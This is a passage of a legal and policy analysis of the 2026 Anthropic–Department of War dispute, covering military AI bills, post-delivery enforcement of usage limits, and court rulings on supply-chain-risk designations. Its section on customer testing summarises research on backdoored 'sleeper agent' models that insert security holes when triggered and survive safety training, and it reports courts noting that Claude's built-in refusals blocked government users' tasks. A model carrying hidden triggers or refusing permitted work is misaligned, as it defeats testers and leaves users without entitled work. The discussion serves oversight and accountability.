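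Toh, however, thinks large-scale analysis of Americans' sensitive data conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. He accepts that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has directly addressed the question. If he is right, an any-lawful-use contract already excludes such analysis, though an agency's lawyers could keep approving it until a court ruled otherwise.

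Toh also explained why bans on "deliberate" surveillance are hard to apply. Brokers do not separate Americans' records from everyone else's, so an analyst who runs a model over a purchased dataset to study foreigners also analyses Americans. The same problem arises with communications that the military intercepts abroad. A law could instead restrict the purchase itself, since auditors can find an invoice much more easily than they can establish what an analyst intended.

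Duffy wants a general privacy law. She doubts that a developer could spot mass surveillance even if it wanted to, because its model might be built into the software of a data broker or a company that runs licence plate readers. She adds that a privacy law would also hurt the AI companies, which have grown by using people's data.

### The bills of 2026

In May and June 2026, U.S. senators introduced several bills on military AI, including Mark Kelly's *S. 4682* (2026), on human judgment, and Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), on accountability. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares these bills with the House and Senate drafts of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy.

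| Measure | Main rules | Latest step of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's bill | Bans AI from nuclear launch decisions, domestic monitoring and profiling, and lethal force without appropriate human judgment; the Secretary may waive the last ban | Introduced |
| Gillibrand's bill | Audits, human review of uncertain outputs, no AI in nuclear targeting | Introduced 2 June |
| Kelly's bill | Commanders must understand the setting in which a weapon operates; records of targeting decisions | Introduced 4 June |
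| Schiff's bill | A named commander accountable for each engagement or type of engagement; tests with civilians realistically present | Introduced 8 June |
| Coons and Reed's bill | Testing, and categories of AI by how much human judgment each needs | Introduced 8 June; the Senate committee largely adopted it |
| Senate defence bill | The three bans in Slotkin's bill, without the waiver; human control, testing and incident records | Reported by committee 16 June |
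| House defence bill | Incident reporting; an updated directive that also covers AI advising on the use of force | Passed by the House 22 July |

None of the rules in the two defence bills was yet law in early December. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that combined the two bills, which both chambers and the President still had to approve. Their announcement does not mention AI, so it does not show which rules survived. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong limits.

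The Senate committee's version went furthest on weapons. It would require that a commander or operator be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the use of force, that weapons have a way for people to take manual control, and that the Department keep records of how the weapons selected targets. The committee also wanted the Department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and its text has less specific protections against domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

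In the earlier example of armed drones patrolling a strait, an officer chose the area and the type of boat, and the model did the rest. The Senate's rules would probably allow this if someone could watch the drones and stop them. Anthropic's contract would have forbidden it. People who want Congress to decide therefore have to accept that it may choose a looser limit than a cautious company would. But the Senate's limit would bind every supplier's model, and OpenAI's clause would then have a legal requirement of human control to refer to.

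Unlike Amodei's argument from reliability, Slotkin's bill includes a test for when the objection to autonomous weapons no longer applies. The Secretary of Defense could waive the bill's ban on these weapons only in extraordinary circumstances, and only if the system made no more errors than trained human operators doing similar work.

As Just Security describes them, these bills would not require the Department to publish its AI contracts, so Warren's complaint would remain. Civilian agencies' contracts now follow the GSA clause, which the executive branch wrote without a vote in Congress.

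### Delay, loose wording and people abroad

Critics who say that Congress is too slow are right so far on privacy, where Duffy herself speaks of "complete congressional inaction". Defence is different because Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year. Coons and Reed introduced their bill on 8 June, and two days later the committee finished a draft that largely followed it. By then, however, US forces had already used AI tools in the bombing of Iran. According to Fudan University, the administration had also asked to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion. Developers' own limits have some value while Congress catches up.

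Officials can also stretch the wording of a statute, as they did to justify the bulk collection of phone records. The Senate draft leaves room for this by keeping the word "appropriate" from Directive 3000.09. A requirement for a stop mechanism or a log of targets is harder to reinterpret. But people still have to check that such requirements are met, and the Arms Control Association reports that the administration proposed a two-thirds budget cut for the office that would run the tests. Even so, a statute has more defenders than a contract, because Congress, inspectors and sometimes courts can challenge a loose reading of it, whereas a contract depends on a supplier that wants to keep its customer.

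The bills' larger weakness is their reliance on human approval. They don't specify how much time or information an officer must have before approving a target. In early tests, the Maven system identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Maven may have improved in the years since, but an officer with a few seconds to decide can't catch many such errors. People also ignore warnings. Just Security cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. If those reports are accurate, requiring a human decision would not have saved the children killed there.

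National laws may also leave foreigners unprotected. The proposed surveillance bans cover people in the United States, so they should protect immigrants whom a ban on surveillance "of Americans" might miss, but they do little for people abroad. None of the Senate bills systematically requires the Department to assess how an AI system might harm civilians before using it. The bills also leave out human rights law, which governs killing outside armed conflict. US strikes on suspected drug traffickers at sea, which have killed more than 200 people, fall under that law, according to Just Security.

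This objection to the bills is a good one, but it gives little reason to prefer contracts, since neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's contract protects foreigners from mass surveillance. Congress could protect people abroad, although they cannot vote for its members. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants clearer international rules on autonomous weapons. Such rules could also bind other countries' armies.

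### Refusing all military work

Some people want developers to sell nothing to armed forces, as Google employees demanded of their company over Project Maven in 2018. Part of their reason is moral, since a company that supplies an army shares some responsibility for what the army does but cannot choose which wars the army fights.

They also have a practical reason, which is that a complete refusal is easier to keep. The company does not have to decide whether summarising intelligence counts as choosing targets. The history of Claude supports this reason, since within about two years the government's use of it grew to include a raid on Venezuela and the bombing of Iran.

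A company that refuses military work can still give in to commercial pressure later. According to an article in Common Dreams, OpenAI once banned military use and later rewrote its policy to allow national security work. The article warns that companies will build risky AI weapons for profit and for fear of being left behind.

The usual reply is that a developer that stays out of military work gives up its influence. It can't negotiate contract terms, its engineers have no chance to notice misuse, and the army buys from someone else. It also withholds help with harmless or defensive work, such as translation or finding flaws in military software. Amodei would add that democracies need the best models to deter their enemies.

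Suppliers have had modest influence so far. Anthropic insisted on two limits and lost its place as a supplier, and Google reportedly agreed that it could not veto lawful operations. The best example of influence is OpenAI's amendment on surveillance, which it could negotiate only because it had a contract. But the amendment followed a public backlash, and outsiders can help create that kind of pressure. A developer that refuses military work can also lobby Congress for a statute without risking military revenue.

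## Can a developer enforce its limits after delivery?

Anthropic and the Department of War fought over two bans that the company could not technically enforce. Once Claude was running on military systems, Anthropic could not see what anyone did with it. OpenAI says it avoids this problem by running its models in the cloud with its own filters. But a developer that can monitor and block requests can also interrupt a military operation, which the Department said it feared from Anthropic.

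### What Anthropic could see and do

The best evidence on Claude Gov is the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which sets out facts that the government did not dispute. Anthropic handed each model to the Department or to one of its main contractors and took no further part in running it. It could not read the prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model.

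The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a limited monitor, which recorded a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block a request or change an answer. The court called the usage policy for the Department's work "a purely contractual limit". The contractors whose platforms carried Claude had agreed to that policy, so Anthropic relied on their promises about what military users would do there.

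Much of this comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had an interest in telling the court that it lacked access, because Michael had accused it of being able to disable Claude during a battle. But the Department and its contractors ran the systems and could have contradicted Ramasamy. The government's lawyers did not, and they themselves relied on his description of the Department's testing. The blogger Zvi had reported that Claude Gov's classifiers could block requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. Unless his sources meant some other deployment, the court's findings are better evidence on both points.

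These facts make remote sabotage much less of a concern. A company with no connection to a model cannot switch it off in the middle of an operation. Nor can it make small updates to a delivered model, as developers can with ordinary software. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Department has to install it in place of the old one. The Department's own record described no technical means by which Anthropic could have reached a model in use.

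The same facts should worry anyone who was relying on Anthropic's limits. If an agency had used Claude Gov to link purchased location records to named Americans, Anthropic would probably never have known. The monitor might have given the prompt a high score, but Anthropic had no access to that score. The court's order doesn't specify which harms the monitor was meant to detect, so the monitor may not have covered surveillance.

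Anthropic could only ask questions, as someone at the company did after the raid in Venezuela. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). But a supplier with no monitoring has to ask such questions to find out whether a customer is keeping to the terms. A contract could at least specify whom the supplier may ask, and about what.

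### Training the next version

The appeals court in Washington was less reassured by Anthropic's lack of access. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, told the lawyers to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time". He said the Department still had a model it could not predict, as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In the September opinion, the majority answered Anthropic's point about the kill switch by writing that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version.

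This is right as a description of the technology. Models go out of date within months, so a military customer that wants to keep up must keep accepting new ones, and the supplier influences what each one will refuse. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the appeals court also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The district court discussed only one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model.

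Training is also the only technical way Anthropic could enforce its limits after delivery. The company could train the next Claude Gov to refuse to match location records to named Americans, and the refusal would work even on a classified network. The Department might well call this tampering, although Anthropic would say it was enforcing its terms.

If the supplier discloses a refusal in the model's documentation, a planner can work around it or buy another model for that task, but an undisclosed refusal could appear for the first time during an operation. Even a disclosed refusal would probably block some searches that Anthropic has no objection to, because the model has only the request and the files that come with it, and cannot check whether the agency has a warrant.

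Other developers also retrain their models. Axios reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested to the appeals court that the main issue was trust, and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". That is a prediction about how Anthropic's managers will behave, and the two courts disagreed about how much the government could rely on it.

### What the customer's tests can find

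According to the district court, the cloud companies and the Department test a new Claude model by checking its security and comparing its behaviour with model baselines and human answers.

This testing is good at finding common faults. If the old version summarised intercepted messages and the new one refuses, testers who run the same prompts on both will notice. They should also notice if the new version is generally less accurate, which is roughly what Michael meant by "drift". The court pointed out that the Department's record did not explain why testing would fail to catch drift or hidden biases.

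Rare faults are harder to find. Suppose testers run 3,000 prompts without a failure. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of that result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But even at one in 2,000, a department that sends a million requests would get about 500 failures. The testers' confidence also depends on the test prompts resembling the real ones, which is difficult to ensure for a future war.

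Testing may not reveal a fault that somebody has hidden on purpose. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who never typed "2024" would have missed the fault. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and training the models on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes just taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely. The researchers planted the fault themselves, so the experiment shows that a supplier could do the same but is no evidence that one has.

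Testers do better if they can examine a model's internals and how it was trained. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, failed. The tests the district court describes are closer to the fourth team's, though the Department may do more in secret.

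Government lawyers therefore had a point when they told the district court in July that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The judge replied in her order that many defence IT suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. The comparison is fair, although an inspector who has the source code of ordinary software can at least read it line by line.

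Even thorough tests don't help the developer enforce its limits, because they show how the model behaves before anyone uses it, and Anthropic's two bans concern what the customer does with it afterwards.

### A service the developer runs

A developer that hosts its own model is much better able to enforce its limits, because it can monitor requests and cut customers off. It can also correct a bad filter within hours, whereas a delivered model would keep its faults until the next version.

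The customer, though, now depends continuously on the developer. A dispute over terms, a technical failure, a badly tuned filter or a government order could stop the customer's work. Anthropic's customers went without its strongest hosted models for weeks after their withdrawal in June 2026.

Michael's fear that a supplier might disable a model during an operation thus applies more to OpenAI's arrangement, as OpenAI describes it, than to Claude Gov, yet the Department accepted that arrangement. Perhaps it trusts OpenAI more, or perhaps the government controls enough of the classified cloud to keep the model running against the company's wishes.

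### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft has used this kind of power against a military customer. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May, after reviewing the Israeli military's use of its products, the company had said that it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see what customers do with its software on their own servers.

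Microsoft opened a new review in August. Its president, Brad Smith, described the findings in a published message to employees on 25 September. He wrote that the reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They had not looked at anything the Israeli defence ministry had stored, he wrote, because Microsoft does not open customers' content in this kind of investigation. The records contained evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, and Smith said this evidence supported parts of The Guardian's account.

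Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith wrote that the company would continue its work to protect the cybersecurity of Israel and other countries in the region. He did not list the disabled services, so outsiders cannot judge how much the ministry lost.

A developer can therefore enforce its terms against a foreign military without reading the customer's files. Microsoft was able to act because it ran the servers. If the ministry had kept the recordings on its own machines, Microsoft would have had no storage records to examine and nothing to turn off.

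But journalists uncovered the project, not Microsoft's controls. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments to customers. His message came seven weeks after the article. The Guardian also reported that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first story. If so, the surveillance may have continued after Microsoft stopped hosting it.

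A developer would also learn less from business records about how customers use a language model. A huge archive of audio stands out on a storage bill, but the bill for a million model requests looks much the same whether the customer is translating manuals or tracing people who attended a protest. The developer would usually have to read at least some of the requests to tell the difference.

A foreign company switched off part of a military's computing in wartime after a newspaper investigation. People who think the surveillance was wrong will be glad, but defence officials in other countries might conclude that it is safer to run the models on their military's own computers.

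### Audits, monitors and fixed versions

To enforce its limits, a developer needs to know how the customer uses its model and have some power to respond, but the customer wants to operate without the developer's knowledge or permission. Claude Gov gave the Department almost complete independence and left Anthropic almost no way to verify how the model was used. A hosted service does roughly the reverse, though a contract could let the developer see requests without letting it stop them.

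An audit would let Anthropic learn whether the Department had kept to the two bans without receiving operational details or a live connection to the system. Claude Gov's monitor already scored the prompts, so the Department could store them with their scores and let auditors with security clearances examine a sample every few months and report to Anthropic.

The auditors would rely on records held by the Department, which could leave its most secret programmes out of the sample, where a breach seems most likely. They would also have to decide what counts as mass surveillance, which would reopen the argument over definitions that the Department wanted to avoid. If they found a breach, Anthropic could end the contract or withhold its next model, but it could not recall the one already in use.

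An outside monitor might be harder to mislead than an auditor who visits a few times a year, but the companies that already stand between developer and customer are poor candidates. Palantir depends on revenue from military customers, and unsurprisingly, one of its executives told the Pentagon about Anthropic's question. To be credible, a monitor would have to be appointed by both sides and funded from a source that neither controls. It would also need access to classified prompts, and security officers have good reasons to limit how many organisations have that access.

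Anthropic argued in its appeal that Hegseth should have considered lesser measures, including "operational controls", before excluding the company. The district court found no discussion of such measures in the Department's record. The appeals court's majority, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, thought Hegseth could reasonably prefer a "clean break" to the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every possible use of Claude. So nobody has tested whether an audit or a monitor would have satisfied both sides.

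Fixed versions address the customer's half of the problem. If the Department has the right to keep a model it has tested, the supplier cannot change that model's behaviour. Claude Gov already worked this way. But fixed models become outdated. A speaker quoted by Axios said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", and an army that keeps an old model while its enemies upgrade gives up capability to stay independent of its supplier.

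The Department could limit that drawback by running the old version while it tests the new one, as GSA envisaged for civilian agencies in its March draft. The experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that access to the training data might help testers more than extra weeks would, but developers guard that data closely. The developer also can't tell from a fixed version how the customer is using it.

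A contract could combine these measures by letting the customer keep a version of the model, requiring the supplier to list in writing everything it has trained that version to refuse, and scheduling an audit some months later. If the Department believed the list, it would have little reason to fear an interruption or a surprise refusal. Anthropic would learn about large breaches, but late. That might be good enough for surveillance, because a programme that tracks a population runs for years and an audit could still lead to its end. It would do much less to enforce the ban on autonomous weapons, because a single breach can kill people before an auditor checks the log.

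## How far can a government go against a company that refuses?

The Department of War could have stopped buying from Anthropic and chosen other suppliers, and neither court that heard the dispute doubted its right to do so. The lawsuits are about what else officials did. After threatening to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Department's terms, they excluded the company from defence systems and told every military contractor to stop dealing with it. US law treats these steps very differently.

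### From a lost contract to compelled supply

Suppose a firm sells translation software and bars all customers from using it in interrogations. The Department wants to use the software for every lawful purpose, and the firm refuses.

| Measure | What happens to the translation firm | Basis in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to buy | It loses the Department as a customer | The government's general freedom to choose suppliers |
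| Excluding the supplier | Other companies also cannot use its software in certain work for the Department | Two statutes on supply chain risk, or ordinary debarment |
| Barring contractors from all dealings with it | An airline that carries troops cannot use the software to translate its website | None, as the government's lawyers conceded |
| Compelling supply | It has to deliver the software, perhaps without its ban on interrogations | The Defense Production Act, untested for this purpose |

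Declining to buy from the company is the easiest step for a government to justify. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court recognised the government's broad freedom to choose its suppliers. The main limit is the First Amendment, which gives contractors some protection against losing work because of what they say. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the President would be unconstitutional. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no, but Lin wrote that earlier cases had already settled the question.

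Exclusion goes further, because it also affects what other companies may use in their work for the government. Agencies usually exclude companies guilty of fraud or other misconduct through debarment, which gives the company notice and a chance to respond. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, pointed out that the Department invoked a rarely used supply chain law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels.

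The Department told Lin that its ordinary powers would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. She replied that contractors generally may not sign subcontracts worth more than $45,000 with a debarred company. But that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and the standard version of Claude may well count as one. The Department's argument therefore had some merit, although Michael had not made it in his memo justifying the designation.

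Hegseth's post of 27 February, which barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", had no such justification. The government's lawyers argued that he could not have meant what he wrote, since he had no authority to order it. Lin rejected this argument because Hegseth ran the Department and had made the order effective immediately, and because the Department could enforce it by quietly passing over contractors that disobeyed. Law firms were already advising clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

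The formal designation that Lin reviewed was far narrower. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the court that contractors remained free to use Claude in work for other customers. Under the designation, it said, they could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Department of War separately told them not to.

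### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. The Act lets the President require a company to accept orders that he considers necessary for national defence, and to fill them before its other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities.

The Act clearly lets the government have its orders filled first, but it is much less clear that the government can also rewrite the seller's terms. Under the regulations, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could argue that its two bans have always been among its terms for military work, and that it has never sold Claude without them.

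The government would have a good argument for ordering Anthropic to lift its usage bans on the model the government already had. The bans were only promises in a contract, so Claude Gov would have been the same product without them. The Defense Production Act also lets the President allocate services on conditions he considers necessary. An order to train a new model without certain refusals would be harder to defend, because Anthropic would have to make something it does not sell. Anthropic would probably also argue that the government was forcing it to express values it rejects.

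The government never invoked the Act against Anthropic, so no court has ruled on these arguments. If it had acted without a statute, the precedent against it would have been *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War.

Lin used the threat as evidence against the government. An order under the Act would have treated Claude as essential to national security, yet days later the Department called the company that supplies it a danger to national security. These positions are not strictly contradictory, since an army can depend on a product and distrust its maker. But an official who seriously feared sabotage would be unlikely to want to force that company to keep supplying the product.

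### An adversary or any person

Hegseth signed two designations on 3 March, each under a different statute. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers, in September 2025. Both statutes require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
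|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who can use it | The Secretary of Defense, for national security systems | The head of an agency, for covered information technology |
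| Notice to the supplier | Not required in advance by the statute | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |

Anthropic had to sue twice because its claims went to different courts, as Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) noted.

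The difference in wording matters more. "Adversary" suggests an enemy, and "subvert" suggests that the enemy is working in secret. Under § 4713, "any person" could be an American company with no hostile aims, and a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks could be said to "manipulate" how the product works. But § 4713 also lists sabotage and malicious functions, so "otherwise manipulate" could reasonably be read as covering only similar conduct, not restrictions that a supplier openly discloses and the customer accepts at purchase.

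### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on retaliation, due process and the limits of § 3252. Her ruling covers the President's order to all agencies, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation.

To support its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the speech. Its lawyers argued that the dispute was over a contract and involved no speech, an issue Dorf on Law had also raised in March. Lin disagreed because Anthropic had publicly explained why it thought these uses of AI were dangerous, and because contract talks can concern matters of great public importance.

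Lin found much of the evidence of motive in the government's own words. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post, and Michael's memo cited the company's statements to the press as one reason the risk had grown. The announcement also came before the paperwork, which she thought made sense only as an attempt to make a public example of Anthropic. Meanwhile, Michael kept negotiating in private. She concluded that the Department could tolerate Anthropic's bargaining position but wanted to punish the company for going public.

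One step in this reasoning is weak. The government's lawyers had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Department's terms would not have prevented the designation. But on 24 February, Hegseth had told Anthropic that it would be designated if it refused those terms. The lawyers' later argument doesn't show that he would have designated the company even if it had accepted them.

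The due process ruling concerned Anthropic's reputation and its right to compete for federal work. The government had publicly labelled it a security threat and barred it from contracts without first showing it the evidence. Lin relied on *Hesai*, decided nine days earlier by the Washington appeals court that was considering Anthropic's other case. In *Hesai*, the court held that the government should have given a company notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a "Chinese military company". Lin thought a hearing would also have helped the Department, because Anthropic could quickly have corrected the Department's belief that the company had access to models already in use.

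Lin then held that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under § 3252. She read the statute as aimed at hidden sabotage, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. The Department had also broken its own procedures:

- It produced no analysis of less intrusive measures.
- Its letters to Congress did not discuss such measures, as the statute requires.
- Michael wrote the risk assessment, although the rules assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence.

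The last failure matters because Michael was also the Department's negotiator, so he was assessing the danger of a company that had just refused him a deal.

Anthropic lost one significant claim, that the President had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that Anthropic had not shown that the President clearly exceeded his constitutional authority, but she still held that the agencies could not carry out his order as a punishment for speech. She granted a permanent injunction but left the Department free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

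### The appeals court's ruling

The § 4713 designation had stayed in force throughout. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend it. Krumins and Ligon recount that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. The judges seemed divided when they heard the case in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson harshly criticized Hegseth's decision.

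On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the court and joined by Rao, gave three main reasons: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion", and a recent dispute over a military operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

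None of these reasons requires that Anthropic intended to harm the government, so a company that openly restricts its product for safety could meet the majority's standard for a supply chain risk. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

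The third reason also depends on a disputed reading of the facts. Katsas wrote that the dispute was over whether Anthropic's bans covered the operation. Lin had found the record unclear on that point, and Amodei's assurance that Anthropic did not object to the operation should have ended any uncertainty about it.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Department had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then given it a fair chance to object. "Promptly" is a generous description because, according to Anthropic's brief, the company didn't receive the full determination until 19 March, 16 days after Hegseth signed it and 10 days after the company sued.

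Henderson dissented. According to the law professor Eugene Volokh in *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (Reason, 2026), she concluded that the statute did not authorise the action, so she did not need to decide the First Amendment claim. In their summary for the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Krumins and Ligon write that she argued Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. This is probably a mistake for "did not", since the majority upheld the exclusion on the ground that Anthropic met the definition.

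### How both rulings can stand

The courts reviewed different orders. Lin's ruling removes the President's ban, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation, so civilian agencies may use Claude again and contractors may do ordinary business with Anthropic. The appeals court's ruling leaves the § 4713 exclusion in place, so the Department can still keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on them. The rulings don't contradict each other on whether Anthropic is an "adversary", because § 3252 requires one while § 4713 covers "any person".

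The courts contradict each other on motive. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day. The reasons he gave under § 4713 also came largely from Michael's memo, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Lin found that he had acted to punish speech. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, but saw "no causal connection between the two".

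Katsas relied on the timing of the Department's action. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Department gave it a large contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January. The Department acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term. Katsas also read Hegseth's post, despite its insults, as a complaint about that refusal.

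His account explains the timing of the Department's action well, since Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied the threat to the contract. Lin's account better explains how far the government went. A refused contract term gives the Department a reason to replace Claude, but it doesn't explain why the President also banned Claude at the housing finance agency, or why Hegseth told contractors to stop buying it for their own offices. Michael's complaints about the press also suggest that publicity played a part.

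The government probably had both motives. The refusal alone might have led to the § 4713 exclusion, while anger at the publicity might have made the other measures much harsher. If so, each court could be largely right about the orders before it. The § 3252 designation would still be the hard case, because it was almost as narrow as the one the appeals court upheld.

### What may happen on appeal

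In October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case, and its petition was still pending in the second half of November. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

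Michigan Public reported that the government was expected to fight Lin's August ruling, but it is unclear whether the government has appealed. It did appeal her March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court had ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin about Hegseth's motive while the Washington ruling stands, the Supreme Court would have more reason to step in.

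### What a supplier can now refuse

Other technology companies fear that officials could blacklist them too, without findings or procedure. Trade associations representing government contractors told Lin that the measures had brought "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Their members did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude, and some had to rebuild what they sold to the government. Four associations also supported Anthropic in the Washington court with TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026). These groups have an interest in limiting the government's power over suppliers, but many of their members compete with Anthropic or could gain from its exclusion.

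After the appeals ruling, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of the four, called the result "troubling". Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that more kinds of conduct now count as a supply chain risk, which leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

A company that has never sold to the Department can refuse to start fairly safely. It does not want the market that exclusion would close, and Lin's ruling protects its ordinary trade with defence contractors. A company whose product is already part of military systems faces more danger. If it insists on a restriction when its contract comes up for renewal, the Department could, under the appeals court's reasoning, exclude it from contractors' work as well.

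Both courts treated public criticism as protected speech, so criticizing the government is in principle safer for a company than refusing its demands. But a company that does both in the same week, as Anthropic did, may be unable to prove which one the government punished it for. It would do better to publish its limits well before a negotiation and write them into its first contract, along with a process for ending the relationship.

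Asking how the military has used a product has also become riskier. A federal court's opinion treated one question to Palantir about Venezuela as a reason for excluding the supplier that asked it. Other suppliers may now stop asking, even if they have no better way to check on a customer.

Restrictions built into a model are the hardest to assess. The majority's first reason applies to every major developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The term "any person" covers OpenAI, which also runs its own filters, as much as it covers Anthropic. OpenAI is safe for now because the Department trusts it, but the ruling gives it little legal protection if that changes.

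### The European rules

A European defence ministry could probably also turn away a company in Anthropic's position. The European Union's 2009 directive on defence purchasing lets a public buyer exclude a company if the buyer finds it not reliable enough to rule out risks to national security. The buyer may rely on secret evidence and does not have to show hostile intent, so the test is closer to § 4713 than to § 3252. Often the ministry would not need this power. If its call for tenders required permission for every lawful use, a company that insisted on its own limits would not be offering what the ministry had asked for.

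European rules do more to keep a government's response narrow. A government can normally exclude a company only from a particular tender, the exclusion must be proportionate, and the company can challenge it before an independent review body. A ministry would struggle to justify an order like Hegseth's, because the EU's general purchasing directive requires contract conditions to relate to what the government is buying. But governments can avoid many of these rules when their essential security interests are at stake, and the defence directive does not cover contracts for intelligence activities. Companies might therefore have the least protection when they refuse to help with surveillance, which may also be the work they have most reason to refuse.

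## Do restrictions cost users and revenue?

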